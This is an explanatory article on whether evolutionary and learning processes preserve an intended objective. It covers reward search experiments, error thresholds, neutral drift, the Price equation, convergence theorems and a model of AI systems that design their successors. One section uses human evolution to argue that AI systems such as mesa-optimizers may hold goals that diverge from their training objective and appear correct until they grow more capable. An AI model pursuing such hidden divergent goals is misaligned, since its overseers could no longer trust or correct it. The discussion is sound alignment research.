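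They interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which a behavior that individuals first have to learn becomes inborn over generations. At first, a creature that didn't rate food highly would never learn to approach it. After many generations, creatures approached food from birth, and the rating mattered less.

Selection may therefore fail to preserve a goal. If a creature heads for food by inherited habit, its evaluation network could rate food as bad and the creature might still leave about as many offspring as its neighbours, at least until learning undid the habit. Selection would then do little to remove the bad goal. Ackley and Littman report an effect they call shielding, which contributed to the eventual extinction of a long-surviving population. The name suggests this mechanism, in which good inherited behaviour shields bad inherited goals from selection. The strength of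 such effects is less certain. Mitchell and Forrest warned in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these creatures or determined its strength.

The creatures' inputs also made their task easier. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network received signals for health and energy, the two quantities that determined which creatures died and which reproduced. A good goal was therefore simple to express. In their own simulations, no input was labelled as important. One of their worlds has 16 states, each written as four binary digits, and four actions that each flip one digit. A state with exactly two 1s adds a point of fitness, and one with three or four 1s subtracts a point. An agent receives the digits but has no built-in information about which patterns are good for it.

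In some of these worlds, the agents evolved goals that tracked fitness fairly accurately. Batali and Grundy expected strong selection for accuracy, because an agent with a badly mistaken goal would learn harmful behaviour. But the evolved goals also contained systematic distortions, which often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive.

### The best goal can differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), give a precise account of why that can happen. An agent learns during its life to collect as much reward as possible. An outer search chooses the reward function, judging each one by the fitness of the agents that learn from it. The best reward function is

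r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the search covers every reward function r that the agent could have, h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over many such lives. One of the available reward functions simply pays out fitness. The best reward function can't produce a lower average fitness than that one, but it may well produce a higher one.

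In one experiment, the agent lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can detect it only by standing on the same square. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. It is 0 if the agent repeats the action at the next step and 0.9 if it repeats the action after ten steps. They varied how much each part counted and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

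| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with fitness as its goal did worst by a wide margin. It plans with a model of the world built from its own experience, which can't represent a worm that moves out of sight. The model predicts food where the agent has eaten before, so the agent gets stuck. With the best reward, an action the agent hasn't tried for ten steps earns about 0.89, six times as much as a worm. An agent that mainly seeks variety keeps checking the corridors, so it eats far more.

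Singh and colleagues' other experiment puts food in two boxes on a larger grid. The agent has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions, and the best of them made hunger less unpleasant whenever a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take enough time to eat.

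These searches tried reward functions across the whole range of possible values without using a genetic algorithm, so neither mutation nor a short run explains the gap between goal and fitness. Perfect selection, with a fixed fitness function and unlimited time, would also favor the agent that seeks variety. That agent's goal would still be variety if exploring became dangerous.

The gap depends on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of such rewards is to make up for short lives, poor senses and flawed models. With enough time in an unchanging world and a good enough learning method, an agent rewarded only for fitness would also have learned the best behaviour in the box experiment. They quote a similar conclusion by Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. If people fully understood how the world works, the most successful goal would be to have as many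 descendants as possible. Since they don't, caring directly about things like eating and sex works better.

As networks become more capable, a substitute goal loses its advantage over the objective that selected them, but it remains in the genome. For the networks to share that objective, further selection would have to replace the substitute, in tests where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

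Another approach is to let the goal change during life. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated creatures modified their own reward functions as they learned. Without outside intervention, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful. This helps when survival is the aim, but it is much less attractive to a designer who chose the original reward for a reason, because the same mechanism could remove that reward too.

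### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the most discussed example of a species whose goals differ from the objective it was selected for. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet few people try to spread their genes as widely as possible. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example in their work on mesa-optimizers, which are systems that are produced by a search process and run a search of their own, possibly for a different goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also argued that selection for reproduction produced creatures that care about other things.

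Nate Soares adds that apes, which can't reason about genetic fitness, eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. When humans gained the ability to reason about fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they went on to invent condoms. If AI systems followed the same path, their goals could look right until the systems became capable enough to satisfy them in new ways.

Quintin Pope objects that evolution acts on genomes and learning rules, and a person's values then develop through a lifetime of learning that evolution doesn't supervise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, directly adjusts the weights of the network that ends up acting. On this view, the human case is poor evidence about what training produces.

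Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, quotes Soares's passage and disputes that humans are a failure. He says humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. He thinks evolution gave people several overlapping drives that lead to children, and no single drive has to work in everyone. If too many of these drives failed, the genes of people who consciously want large families would spread. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, there should be remains of earlier technological species that died out, and nobody has found any. This last argument is weak because the lack of remains also means that Earth offers only one known case.

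Several commenters reply that Cannell is using the wrong measure. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while a species declines. One commenter imagines a gene that helps its carriers a little but harms every member of the species. Suppose, for example, that carriers always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the harm reduces everyone's number of offspring as the gene spreads, halving it once all carry the gene. The harm is the same for everyone, so carriers keep their 10% advantage and the gene takes over. Each individual then has 0.55 times as many offspring as before (1.1 × 0.5), and a stable population begins to collapse.

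Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and whole species, which have evolved defences against such genes. His critics accept this but say selection within a species is much stronger. They also disagree about whether evolution will correct today's low birth rates. One commenter notes that groups with few children will shrink and groups with many will replace them. Another doubts that this matters, because culture and technology change within a few generations and selection is slow by comparison.

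Which of these arguments apply to networks that engineers evolve depends on what the genome contains. In the Atari experiments by Such and colleagues, the genome specified every weight, and the networks didn't learn while they played. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) contrasts genetic algorithms of this kind, where selection does all the optimizing, with evolution that prepares a network for later learning. Under Pope's distinction, these algorithms belong with gradient descent because both act on the weights that produce the final behaviour, so the human case is weak evidence about them. The four tied rules are still a problem for both methods, since gradient descent also reduces errors only on the examples it gets.

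The architecture search by Real and colleagues, in which each child learned its own weights, is closer to the human case, as are AlphaEvolve and ASI-Evolve when they evolve programs that train networks. Pope's objection is much weaker here, because selection acts on the learner and learning produces the behaviour. But engineers normally choose the training signal themselves, whereas evolution also had to produce hunger, pain and pleasure. The closest parallels are experiments that select among different rewards, such as those by Ackley and Littman and by Singh and colleagues.

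Cannell's measure of success doesn't carry over well to evolutionary algorithms. Most of them fix the size of the population, so a candidate can gain places only if others lose them, which matches his critics' description of genes competing for relative frequency. His claim that only the score matters may suit natural selection, which has no further purpose. But engineers have a purpose beyond the score, and Krcah's falling creatures got excellent scores without achieving it.

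His argument about correction is stronger, as long as selection continues. If the cleaning robot's team adds test rooms with sand in the middle of the floor, robots that use their dirt sensors will start to replace wall-followers. But if the team ends the run and installs copies of the winning network in a thousand homes, selection stops, and a wall-follower will keep following walls. Even if the run continues, correction takes generations, and the robots in each generation act on the goals they already have.

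## Can an inherited encoding carry an objective unchanged through many generations?

An inherited encoding can carry an objective unchanged for a very long time if its designers protect the part that specifies the objective from mutation, or repair that part each time it is copied. Under ordinary mutation, the part lasts only if it helps the networks that carry it reproduce more. Even if it is copied perfectly, the objective may change, because the part's effect depends on the rest of the network.

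### Copying a message

Suppose the cleaning robot's team has written an objective into the genome as a passage of L binary symbols, and mutation flips each symbol with probability u at each copying. The chance that a child receives the whole passage intact is

(1 − u)ᴸ

and the chance that it stays intact through t generations of one lineage is (1 − u)ᴸᵗ, ignoring the rare mutation that reverses an earlier one. With L = 1,000 and u = 0.0001, the chance is about 90% for one generation and about 0.005% for 100.

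Some viruses copy their genes about this accurately. Domingo and Perales (2019), in *Viral quasispecies*, give a rate of 0.0001 mutations per symbol copied for Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. A Qβ genome differs from the population's most common sequence by one or two mutations on average. Coronaviruses have a proofreading mechanism that makes their copying about 15 times as accurate. An improvement of that size would raise the passage's chance of lasting 100 generations from 0.005% to 51%.

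Repetition works much better. Suppose the genome holds three copies of the passage, and each time the genome is copied, a repair program compares them symbol by symbol and corrects any symbol that disagrees with the other two. An error becomes permanent only if two copies have errors at the same position in the same generation. The chance of this is about 3u², or three in 100 million per position, so the passage has a 99.7% chance of lasting 100 generations. With five copies, three would need to have errors at the same position in the same generation, and the passage would have about a 99% chance of lasting a million generations.

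The program has to repair the copies frequently. If it compares the three copies only once, after 100 generations, each will have collected about ten errors, and the chance that no two copies share an error is about 75%.

### Selection as a substitute for repair

Selection can also keep a passage in the population without repairing anything, if damaged copies leave fewer descendants. The chemist Manfred Eigen described the limit of this protection in 1971, in work on the origin of life. Suppose a genome with the intact passage leaves s times as many offspring as a genome with any damaged version. Only a fraction (1 − u)ᴸ of those offspring are intact, so for every offspring of a damaged genome, an intact genome leaves s(1 − u)ᴸ intact ones. The intact type persists only if this number is greater than 1, which means that, approximately,

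u < ln(s)/L

where ln is the natural logarithm. This limit is the error threshold. For s = 10, ln(s) is about 2.3, so a passage of 1,000 symbols persists if the error rate is below about 0.0023, or 2.3 errors per copy.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) derives the threshold from a simple model with one favoured sequence. In that model, the long-run share of the population that carries the intact passage is (s(1 − u)ᴸ − 1)/(s − 1). For s = 10 and L = 1,000, the shares are as follows:

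| Error rate per symbol | Average errors per copy | Long-run share with the intact passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0% |

At the lowest rate in the table, a single lineage has almost no chance of keeping the passage for 100 generations, yet 89% of the population carries it indefinitely. Mutations keep damaging the passage, but descendants of intact genomes keep replacing the damaged ones. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that above the threshold, the original disappears or survives only because some mutations happen to restore it.

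The same formula gives the maximum length of a passage that selection can maintain, which is about 23,000 symbols when s = 10 and u = 0.0001. In theories of the origin of life, this limit leads to Eigen's paradox. The first self-copying molecules made so many errors that they could not have been long enough to encode the machinery for copying more accurately. An evolutionary algorithm avoids the problem if its repair program is outside the genome, where mutation cannot damage it.

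Tejero and colleagues argue that selection continues beyond the threshold but favours a different type, whereas many accounts describe the threshold as the point where mutation overpowers selection. At an error rate of 0.003, an intact genome has ten offspring for every one that a damaged genome has, but only 5% of the ten are intact, an average of half an intact offspring. The damaged genome's one offspring is also damaged, but mutation can do this type no further harm, so it fully replaces itself and outcompetes the intact type.

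Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, warns against treating the threshold as a general law, because whether and where it exists depends on how fitness varies across all possible genotypes. The usual calculation assumes that every damaged genome can still reproduce, and Wilke cites a mathematical proof that no threshold exists if some mutations are lethal. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* reaches the opposite conclusion. The disagreement matters less for an inherited objective than for a virus, because a robot with a damaged objective will usually still move and collect some dirt.

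### Error thresholds in genetic algorithms

Eigen's calculation assumes an infinite population. Ochoa, in *Error Thresholds in Genetic Algorithms*, gives an approximate correction for a population of M genomes:

u < ln(s)/L − 2√(s − 1)/(L√M)

For s = 10 and L = 1,000, this lowers the threshold from 0.0023 to 0.0017 in a population of 100 and only to 0.00224 in a population of 10,000.

Ochoa then looked for thresholds in genetic algorithms working on harder problems. She started each run with a random population and a high mutation rate. She let the population settle for at least 10,000 generations, lowered the rate slightly, and repeated these two steps until the rate reached zero. At each rate she recorded the consensus sequence, made up of the most common symbol at each position. The consensus kept changing at rates above the threshold and was stable below it.

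The results broadly agreed with Eigen's formula. Longer genotypes had lower thresholds per symbol, and stronger selection raised the threshold considerably. Population size mattered mainly below about 50. Crossover lowered the threshold slightly on the most irregular artificial problems but made no clear difference on the practical ones.

One practical problem was to design the lightest aircraft wing that would not buckle. The genotype had 160 binary digits, and most of the consensus became random above about 1.5 mutations per genotype. In four problems about choosing valuable objects to fit in knapsacks, this happened at about 1.0 to 1.2. Each plot came from a single run, so these figures are rough. *Optimal Mutation Rates and Selection Pressure in Genetic Algorithms*, an earlier paper by Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton, reports comparable effects on an abstract problem and an industrial one.

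These thresholds are close to 1/L, a mutation rate that many practitioners recommend for efficient search and that averages one mutation per genotype. Ochoa's experiments support this rule for irregular problems with populations above 50 and selection about as strong as she used. At that rate, a child has a 37% chance of being an exact copy of its parent. For a genome of 10,000 symbols, 1/L is 0.0001, the same rate as in the example of the 1,000-symbol passage. A team that uses this rate to search efficiently will therefore lose such a passage within a few dozen generations in most lineages, unless selection or repair protects it.

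### Passages that don't affect the score

Six of the digits in the wing problem were random even at low mutation rates. They specified fine details of the thickness of the first two panels, and changing them made no difference to the wing's score, so selection had no effect on them.

An inherited objective may be in the same position. If the intact passage gives its carriers no advantage, s is 1 and ln(s) is 0, so the threshold is zero and any mutation rate above zero exceeds it. The passage then changes by neutral drift, in which mutation introduces new versions and chance determines which spread. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most molecular evolution happens this way.

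A larger population doesn't slow these changes. In a population of N genomes, about N × L × u new mutations appear in the passage each generation. Each starts in a single genome, and a neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. N cancels, so on average L × u mutations spread per generation. For the passage of 1,000 symbols, that is one change every ten generations. After 10,000 generations, about 57% of the symbols would match the original, compared with 50% expected by chance.

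A particular version of the passage can take over faster because of selection elsewhere in the genome. If a mutation greatly improves the robot's wheels, its carriers spread quickly, along with whatever version of the passage the first carrier had. Crossover can separate the mutation from that version, but many of the methods used for large networks don't use crossover.

An objective that lowers the score survives less well than one subject only to drift. Suppose an inherited rule makes the robot slow down near a cat, and the robot leaves 1% fewer offspring as a result. If 99% of the population has the rule at first, about 39% will have it after 500 generations and fewer than 1% after 1,000, even if mutation never changes it. The team could prevent this by adding cats to the test rooms and penalising collisions heavily enough to outweigh the dirt the robot misses by slowing down.

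In *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning*, Galván (2021) discusses neutral mutations, such as any change to the image-classifier gene mentioned earlier, which has no counterpart in the finished network. Galván suggests that an algorithm could save time by not testing children whose mutations are neutral, since their networks are the same as their parents'. This would be safe for the current generation, but the untested gene could keep changing. If a later mutation reconnected it to the network, it might do something different from what it did before.

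In 2021, Galván knew of no studies of neutrality in the evolution of deep networks. He says researchers disagree about whether neutrality helps evolutionary algorithms search, partly because they define it differently and test it on different problems. The arithmetic of drift doesn't depend on whether neutrality helps, but how much of a deep network's genome is neutral has to be measured case by case.

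Even a useful passage can change if several versions work equally well. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, a study of RNA molecules, calculates separate error thresholds for an exact sequence and for the folded shape it produces. Many sequences can fold into the same shape, so a population may keep the shape after losing the sequence. Similarly, if 500 of the 1,000 symbols in the robot's passage have no effect on its behaviour, the error threshold for the behaviour roughly doubles, because only the other 500 count towards it. This helps a team preserve behaviour in the tests, but it is less useful for keeping the passage readable or preserving its effect in untested situations.

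### Survival of the flattest

The damaged type in Eigen's model takes over above the threshold because it is robust, meaning that mutations rarely make it worse. Even when two types both work well, a lower-scoring type that tolerates mutation can replace a higher-scoring one that most mutations spoil. Biologists call this survival of the flattest because they picture fitness as height on a landscape where neighbouring points are similar genotypes, and a robust type occupies a broad, flat peak.

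Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested the idea with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Their 2001 paper, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, describes 40 pairs of populations. The populations in each pair shared an ancestor and environment, but one had a mutation rate four times as high. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself much faster than its counterpart. When the researchers made the two compete, the faster program won at low mutation rates and the slower, more robust one won at high rates. Caltech's account of the experiment quotes Wilke as saying that organisms can trade replication speed for robustness, and vice versa.

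The effect also occurs in small populations. Wilke's 2005 review describes later experiments by Comas and colleagues in which the more robust program consistently won at high mutation rates in populations of 250. Wilke knew of no experiment at the time that clearly showed such effects in viruses, but Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, cites one from 2007.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the effect when the peak has the shape of a bell curve and mutations are random steps in any direction. A population settled around a peak grows each generation by the factor

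λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak and d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary. The ratio ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width, so a narrow peak has a high ν.

Suppose genotypes vary in two dimensions. One peak has a height of 2 and a ν of 1. The other is half as high but ten times as wide, so its ν is 0.01. Each generation, the tall peak's population grows by a factor of 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, and the flat peak's by 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. The model tracks only the populations' relative shares, so factors below 1 don't mean that they die out. The flat peak's population grows about 18% per generation relative to the tall peak's. If it starts at a thousandth of the size, it becomes the larger population after about 41 generations.

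| Dimensions | Mutations | Growth on the tall peak | Growth on the flat peak | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Large | 0.76 | 0.90 | Flat |
| 2 | Ten times smaller | 1.81 | 0.99 | Tall |
| 20 | Ten times smaller | 0.74 | 0.90 | Flat |

Smaller mutations restore the tall peak's lead, but raising the number of dimensions to 20 reverses the result again. In more dimensions, a mutation has more ways to carry a child off a narrow peak. A neural network's genome may have thousands or millions of dimensions, although many may have little effect on the score, and real peaks are unlikely to be neat bell curves.

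So a population can lose an objective even when the tests are good. Suppose robots that steer by the dirt sensor have twice as many offspring as robots that follow walls, but their behaviour depends on many precisely set weights, while wall-following needs only a few rough ones. A high mutation rate can then let the wall-followers take over, although the tests score the sensor-users higher. Lowering the mutation rate would help the sensor-users, as would encoding their behaviour more robustly.

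The formula applies to random mutation that is equally likely in both directions. Harris says this assumption does not suit AI systems that design their own successors, since their changes are deliberate and may never be reversed. The assumption fits the small random weight changes in the Atari experiments by Such and colleagues much better than it fits the edits a language model proposes in AlphaEvolve.

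### Exact copies in digital storage

Viruses can't avoid copying errors, but in an evolutionary algorithm programmers add mutation on purpose. They can exempt any part of the encoding from mutation, as AlphaEvolve does with all the code outside its marked blocks. The remaining errors come from faulty hardware, software bugs and people editing the wrong file. A program can detect most of these by comparing the file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, with that of the original, and can then restore the file from a backup.

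In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply this reasoning to whether artificial general intelligence could make an institution's values permanent. They argue that such systems would make it possible to store complex values digitally, and that error correction could keep the stored values accurate for a very long time. Copies in many places would protect the values from large accidents. They think institutions could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

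This is convincing as an argument about storage. Five copies with regular repairs already last a million generations in the example above, and more are easy to add. But that calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. Suppose a single fault, such as a bug in the repair program, has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of corrupting every copy in the same way. The risk is only 0.01% over 100 generations, but 63% over a million, however many copies there are. Storing the copies in different places guards against fires and floods, but the team also needs repair programs that don't share code to guard against a bug that affects every copy.

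Exact storage preserves an objective most easily if the system keeps its goals separate from everything else it learns. A designer could then protect a small file of values while the rest of the system changed freely. A plain list of weights has no such file. The designer can still store the entire network, but can't improve that copy while keeping it unchanged.

### The same passage with a different reader

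Even a separate, perfectly preserved file affects the system only through the parts that use it. For example, the list of seeds in the Atari experiments needs its random number generator, and a HyperNEAT rule needs its map of unit positions. If those parts also evolve, the file's meaning can change even when its contents are copied without error.

Suppose the cleaning robot learns during its life from a reward module, and the team freezes the module after the first generation. The module calculates

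reward = a − 5b

where a and b are two signals from the robot's perception network. In generation 1, a is the number of grams of dirt the robot has just picked up, and b is 1 if the robot hits something fragile and 0 otherwise. The team lets the perception network go on evolving so that the robot can learn to recognise new kinds of dirt. The test rooms contain no vases and no dark carpets. By generation 400, a still measures dirt, but b has drifted and now responds to dark carpet instead of collisions.

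| Event | Signals in generation 1 | Reward in generation 1 | Signals in generation 400 | Reward in generation 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up 2 grams from a pale floor | a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | 2 |
| Picks up 2 grams and breaks a vase | a = 2, b = 1 | −3 | a = 2, b = 0 | 2 |
| Picks up 2 grams from a dark carpet | a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | a = 2, b = 1 | −3 |

A checksum would confirm that the formula is the same in both generations, but the later robot learns nothing from breaking a vase and instead learns to avoid dark carpets. Only the first event occurs in the test rooms, so the change doesn't affect the score and selection doesn't correct it.

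Selection would correct a change that harmed dirt collection. If the two signals were swapped, the frozen module would reward collisions and penalise picking up dirt. A robot that learned from it would avoid dirt, score badly and leave few offspring. The part of the reader used in the tests therefore stays roughly compatible with the module, while the rest can drift.

The team could freeze the perception network as well. Then b would keep responding to the same pictures in the same way, but the robot could no longer learn to recognise new kinds of dirt. As a compromise, the team could keep the original perception network for the reward module alone and let a second one evolve to steer the robot. The reward would then keep its original meaning in rooms like those of generation 1. In a house full of objects that the original network can't recognise, that network's signal for "fragile" might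 be wrong from the start. If the team fits a new camera that shows colours differently, the frozen weights may also respond to different things in the room.

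## What do the theorems about selection guarantee?

The main theorems about selection guarantee that, under various conditions, average fitness rises, the best solution found stays on record, or almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach. These guarantees help preserve a value only if it raises fitness. The same process that improves fitness removes a value that lowers it.

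### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population, has a trait of size zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring per member. The average trait is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ, and the average number of offspring is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ. The fraction of the next generation that descends from type i is

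qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄

If zᵢ′ is the average trait of those descendants, the population's average changes by

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ turns this into

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the selection term, which comes from some types leaving more descendants than others. The second is the inheritance term, which comes from descendants differing from their ancestors. In statistical notation, the equation is

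Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where E is the average over the population. The covariance, Cov, is positive if types with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

To apply this to a value, let z be 1 for a network that holds the value and 0 for one that doesn't, so z̄ is the share of holders. Suppose half the population holds the value and leaves an average of 1.0 offspring each, while the other half lacks it and leaves 1.1. The overall average is 1.05. If every child inherits its parent's value exactly, the inheritance term is zero. The covariance is 0.5 − 1.05 × 0.5 = −0.025, and dividing by 1.05 gives −0.024, so the share of holders falls from 50% to 47.6% in one generation. If the fitness difference stays the same, the share is 28% after 10 generations, 8% after 25 and 0.8% after 50, even though the value is always copied exactly.

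Errors in copying would add to the loss. If 2% of the holders' children lost the value, the inheritance term would be −0.476 × 0.02, or about −0.01, and the share would drop to 46.7%. But the inheritance term can also be positive. If the designers reinstall the value in one in 22 of the children whose parents lacked it, this exactly offsets selection, and the share stays at 50%. If they reinstall it in one in 11, the value eventually spreads to the whole population, even though it reduces fitness.

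Price also applied the equation at two levels, to groups and to the members of each group. For example, two groups of equal size might have 80% holders in the first and 20% in the second. In both groups, networks without the value leave 10% more offspring than holders, but the holders' cooperation gives every network in the first group 50% more offspring. The share of holders falls from 80% to 78.4% in the first group and from 20% to 18.5% in the second, yet it rises from 50% to 53.6% overall because the first group grows faster. If networks never move between groups and these fitnesses stay fixed, the gain is temporary, because the first group takes over and the value continues to decline inside it.

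The covariance doesn't show why holders of a value leave more or fewer offspring, so it is also positive for a value that spreads only because its holders have better wheels. If w is the number of offspring each type actually left, the selection term also includes the effects of luck.

Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have criticised the equation as a tautology that people mistake for a model. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, but argues that much of mathematics is rewriting the same thing in a more useful form. The equation describes only a single step, so predicting further ahead requires extra assumptions. For example, the figure of 0.8% after 50 generations depends on the 10% difference staying constant.

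### Fisher's theorem and average fitness

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Harris derives a version of it by making fitness itself the trait in the Price equation. If there is no mutation and each type's fitness is fixed, the inheritance term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

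A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example above, the variance is 0.0025, and the average rises from 1.05 to 1.0524 because the share of holders falls from 50% to 47.6%. The average keeps rising until every network has the fitness of the best type in the original population.

With mutation, average fitness can fall. Most mutations are harmful, so the inheritance term is usually negative, and it may outweigh the selection term. A population can also move off its highest fitness peak to a lower, flatter one where mutations do less harm, an effect called "survival of the flattest".

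According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026), Fisher's claim covered only the part of the change in fitness that comes from genes becoming more or less common while each gene's average effect on fitness stays constant. Any change in those effects belongs to a separate term. The claim is therefore narrower than a prediction that fitness will rise, and in 1941 Fisher insisted that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) notes that the theorem holds exactly only under very restricted assumptions.

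Changes in the environment can completely cancel the gain from selection. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) extends the theorem to include these changes. In the extreme case it gives, fitness means success relative to the population's average. Average fitness is then always 1, so environmental change must exactly cancel the effect of selection. For instance, if ten cleaning robots share a room with 400 grams of dirt and collect all of it, they average 40 grams each, however they behave. Robots that push others aside may replace robots that give way, but the average stays at 40 grams.

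### Rudolph's theorem and the best solution found

Engineers often care more about the best candidate than about the average. *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) proved that the canonical genetic algorithm does not converge to the best possible solution, but a version that keeps the best solution found so far does. The canonical algorithm uses roulette-wheel selection and crossover, as in Goldberg's example, with a constant mutation rate. An algorithm converges in this sense if the probability that its population contains an optimal string approaches 1 as the number of generations grows without limit.

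The proof uses the fact that mutation can flip any combination of digits, so any population can turn into any other in one generation. The probability of each possible population therefore settles at a fixed value above zero in the long run. Some of these populations have no optimal string, so the probability that the population contains one settles below 1.

In Goldberg's problem, the optimal string is 11111. Suppose all four members of the population are copies of it and the mutation rate is 0.001 per digit. The chance that mutation damages all four in the same generation is about 6 in 10 billion. Given unlimited time, this will happen, and mutation will also rebuild the string. Rudolph concludes that the algorithm loses and finds the optimum infinitely often. He adds that changing the mutation rate over time doesn't fix this by itself.

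The version that converges stores a copy of the best string so far. This copy doesn't breed, and only a better string can replace it. Each generation has some chance of producing the optimum, and once stored it is never replaced, so the probability that it has been stored approaches 1. The proof doesn't cover elitism in which the best string also breeds, but Rudolph cites earlier proofs that do. His later *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which elitist algorithms converge in any search space, not just on binary strings.

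*Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) explains that convergence needs variation that can reach every solution, to find the optimum, and elitism, to keep it. Freezing a passage of the genotype violates the first condition, because the search can no longer reach genotypes with a different passage. But if mutation can still reach every combination of the other digits, the theorem applies to the smaller search space. The algorithm will eventually find the best network that carries the passage, even if networks without it could score higher.

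"Eventually" may be a very long time. Rudolph points out that convergence is of little practical interest for a finite problem, since trying every solution would also find the optimum. The wing design mentioned earlier has a genotype of 160 digits, and testing all 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ versions at a billion per second would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) studies the more practical question of how long an elitist algorithm takes to first reach an optimum. That time depends heavily on the problem. At a mutation rate of 0.001, changing one particular digit takes about 1,000 children on average. If three particular digits have to change at once because every string in between scores worse, it takes about a billion.

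The theorem also assumes that the fitness function never changes. If the cleaning robot's team revises the tests, the recorded string may no longer be the best. And if a wall-follower is the first robot to reach the maximum score, a sensor-guided robot with an equal score can't replace it.

### Programs that design their successors

Rudolph's proofs assume that later random mutations can undo earlier ones. Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors drops that assumption. The model is a tree that starts from one program. Each program proposes one or more possible successors, each with a certain probability, and no program appears twice.

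In this model, people control a program's fitness, which is how many computing resources they give to its descendants. They may base it on the program's performance at some task, or on their own judgement after talking to the program or testing its successors. But they don't control which successors a program proposes. Harris treats the proposals as a mechanical result of running the program.

Without further assumptions, fitness can fall forever. Suppose each program proposes only one successor, and fitness along the chain is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Every generation contains only one design, so there are no alternatives to select from. People can reduce the resources they give to the chain, but they can't make it produce a better program.

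A program's long-run success depends on its descendants. For example, suppose programs A and B start in equal numbers. Program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
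| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99% |

Harris measures this long-run growth with the lineage exponent,

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

where Zₙ(s) is the size of program n's lineage after s generations and the limit is for large s. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. If fitness keeps swinging over longer and longer periods, the limit may not exist, and Harris then uses an upper and a lower exponent.

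A descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. In one of Harris's examples, every program has one slightly fitter successor and one slightly less fit, and the differences halve each generation. The root has a fitness of 1 and an exponent of 2. A lineage that starts with the less fit successor has an exponent of 1, so it dies out even if every later successor is the fitter one. In the end, only the lineage with the fitter successor at every step keeps a share of the population.

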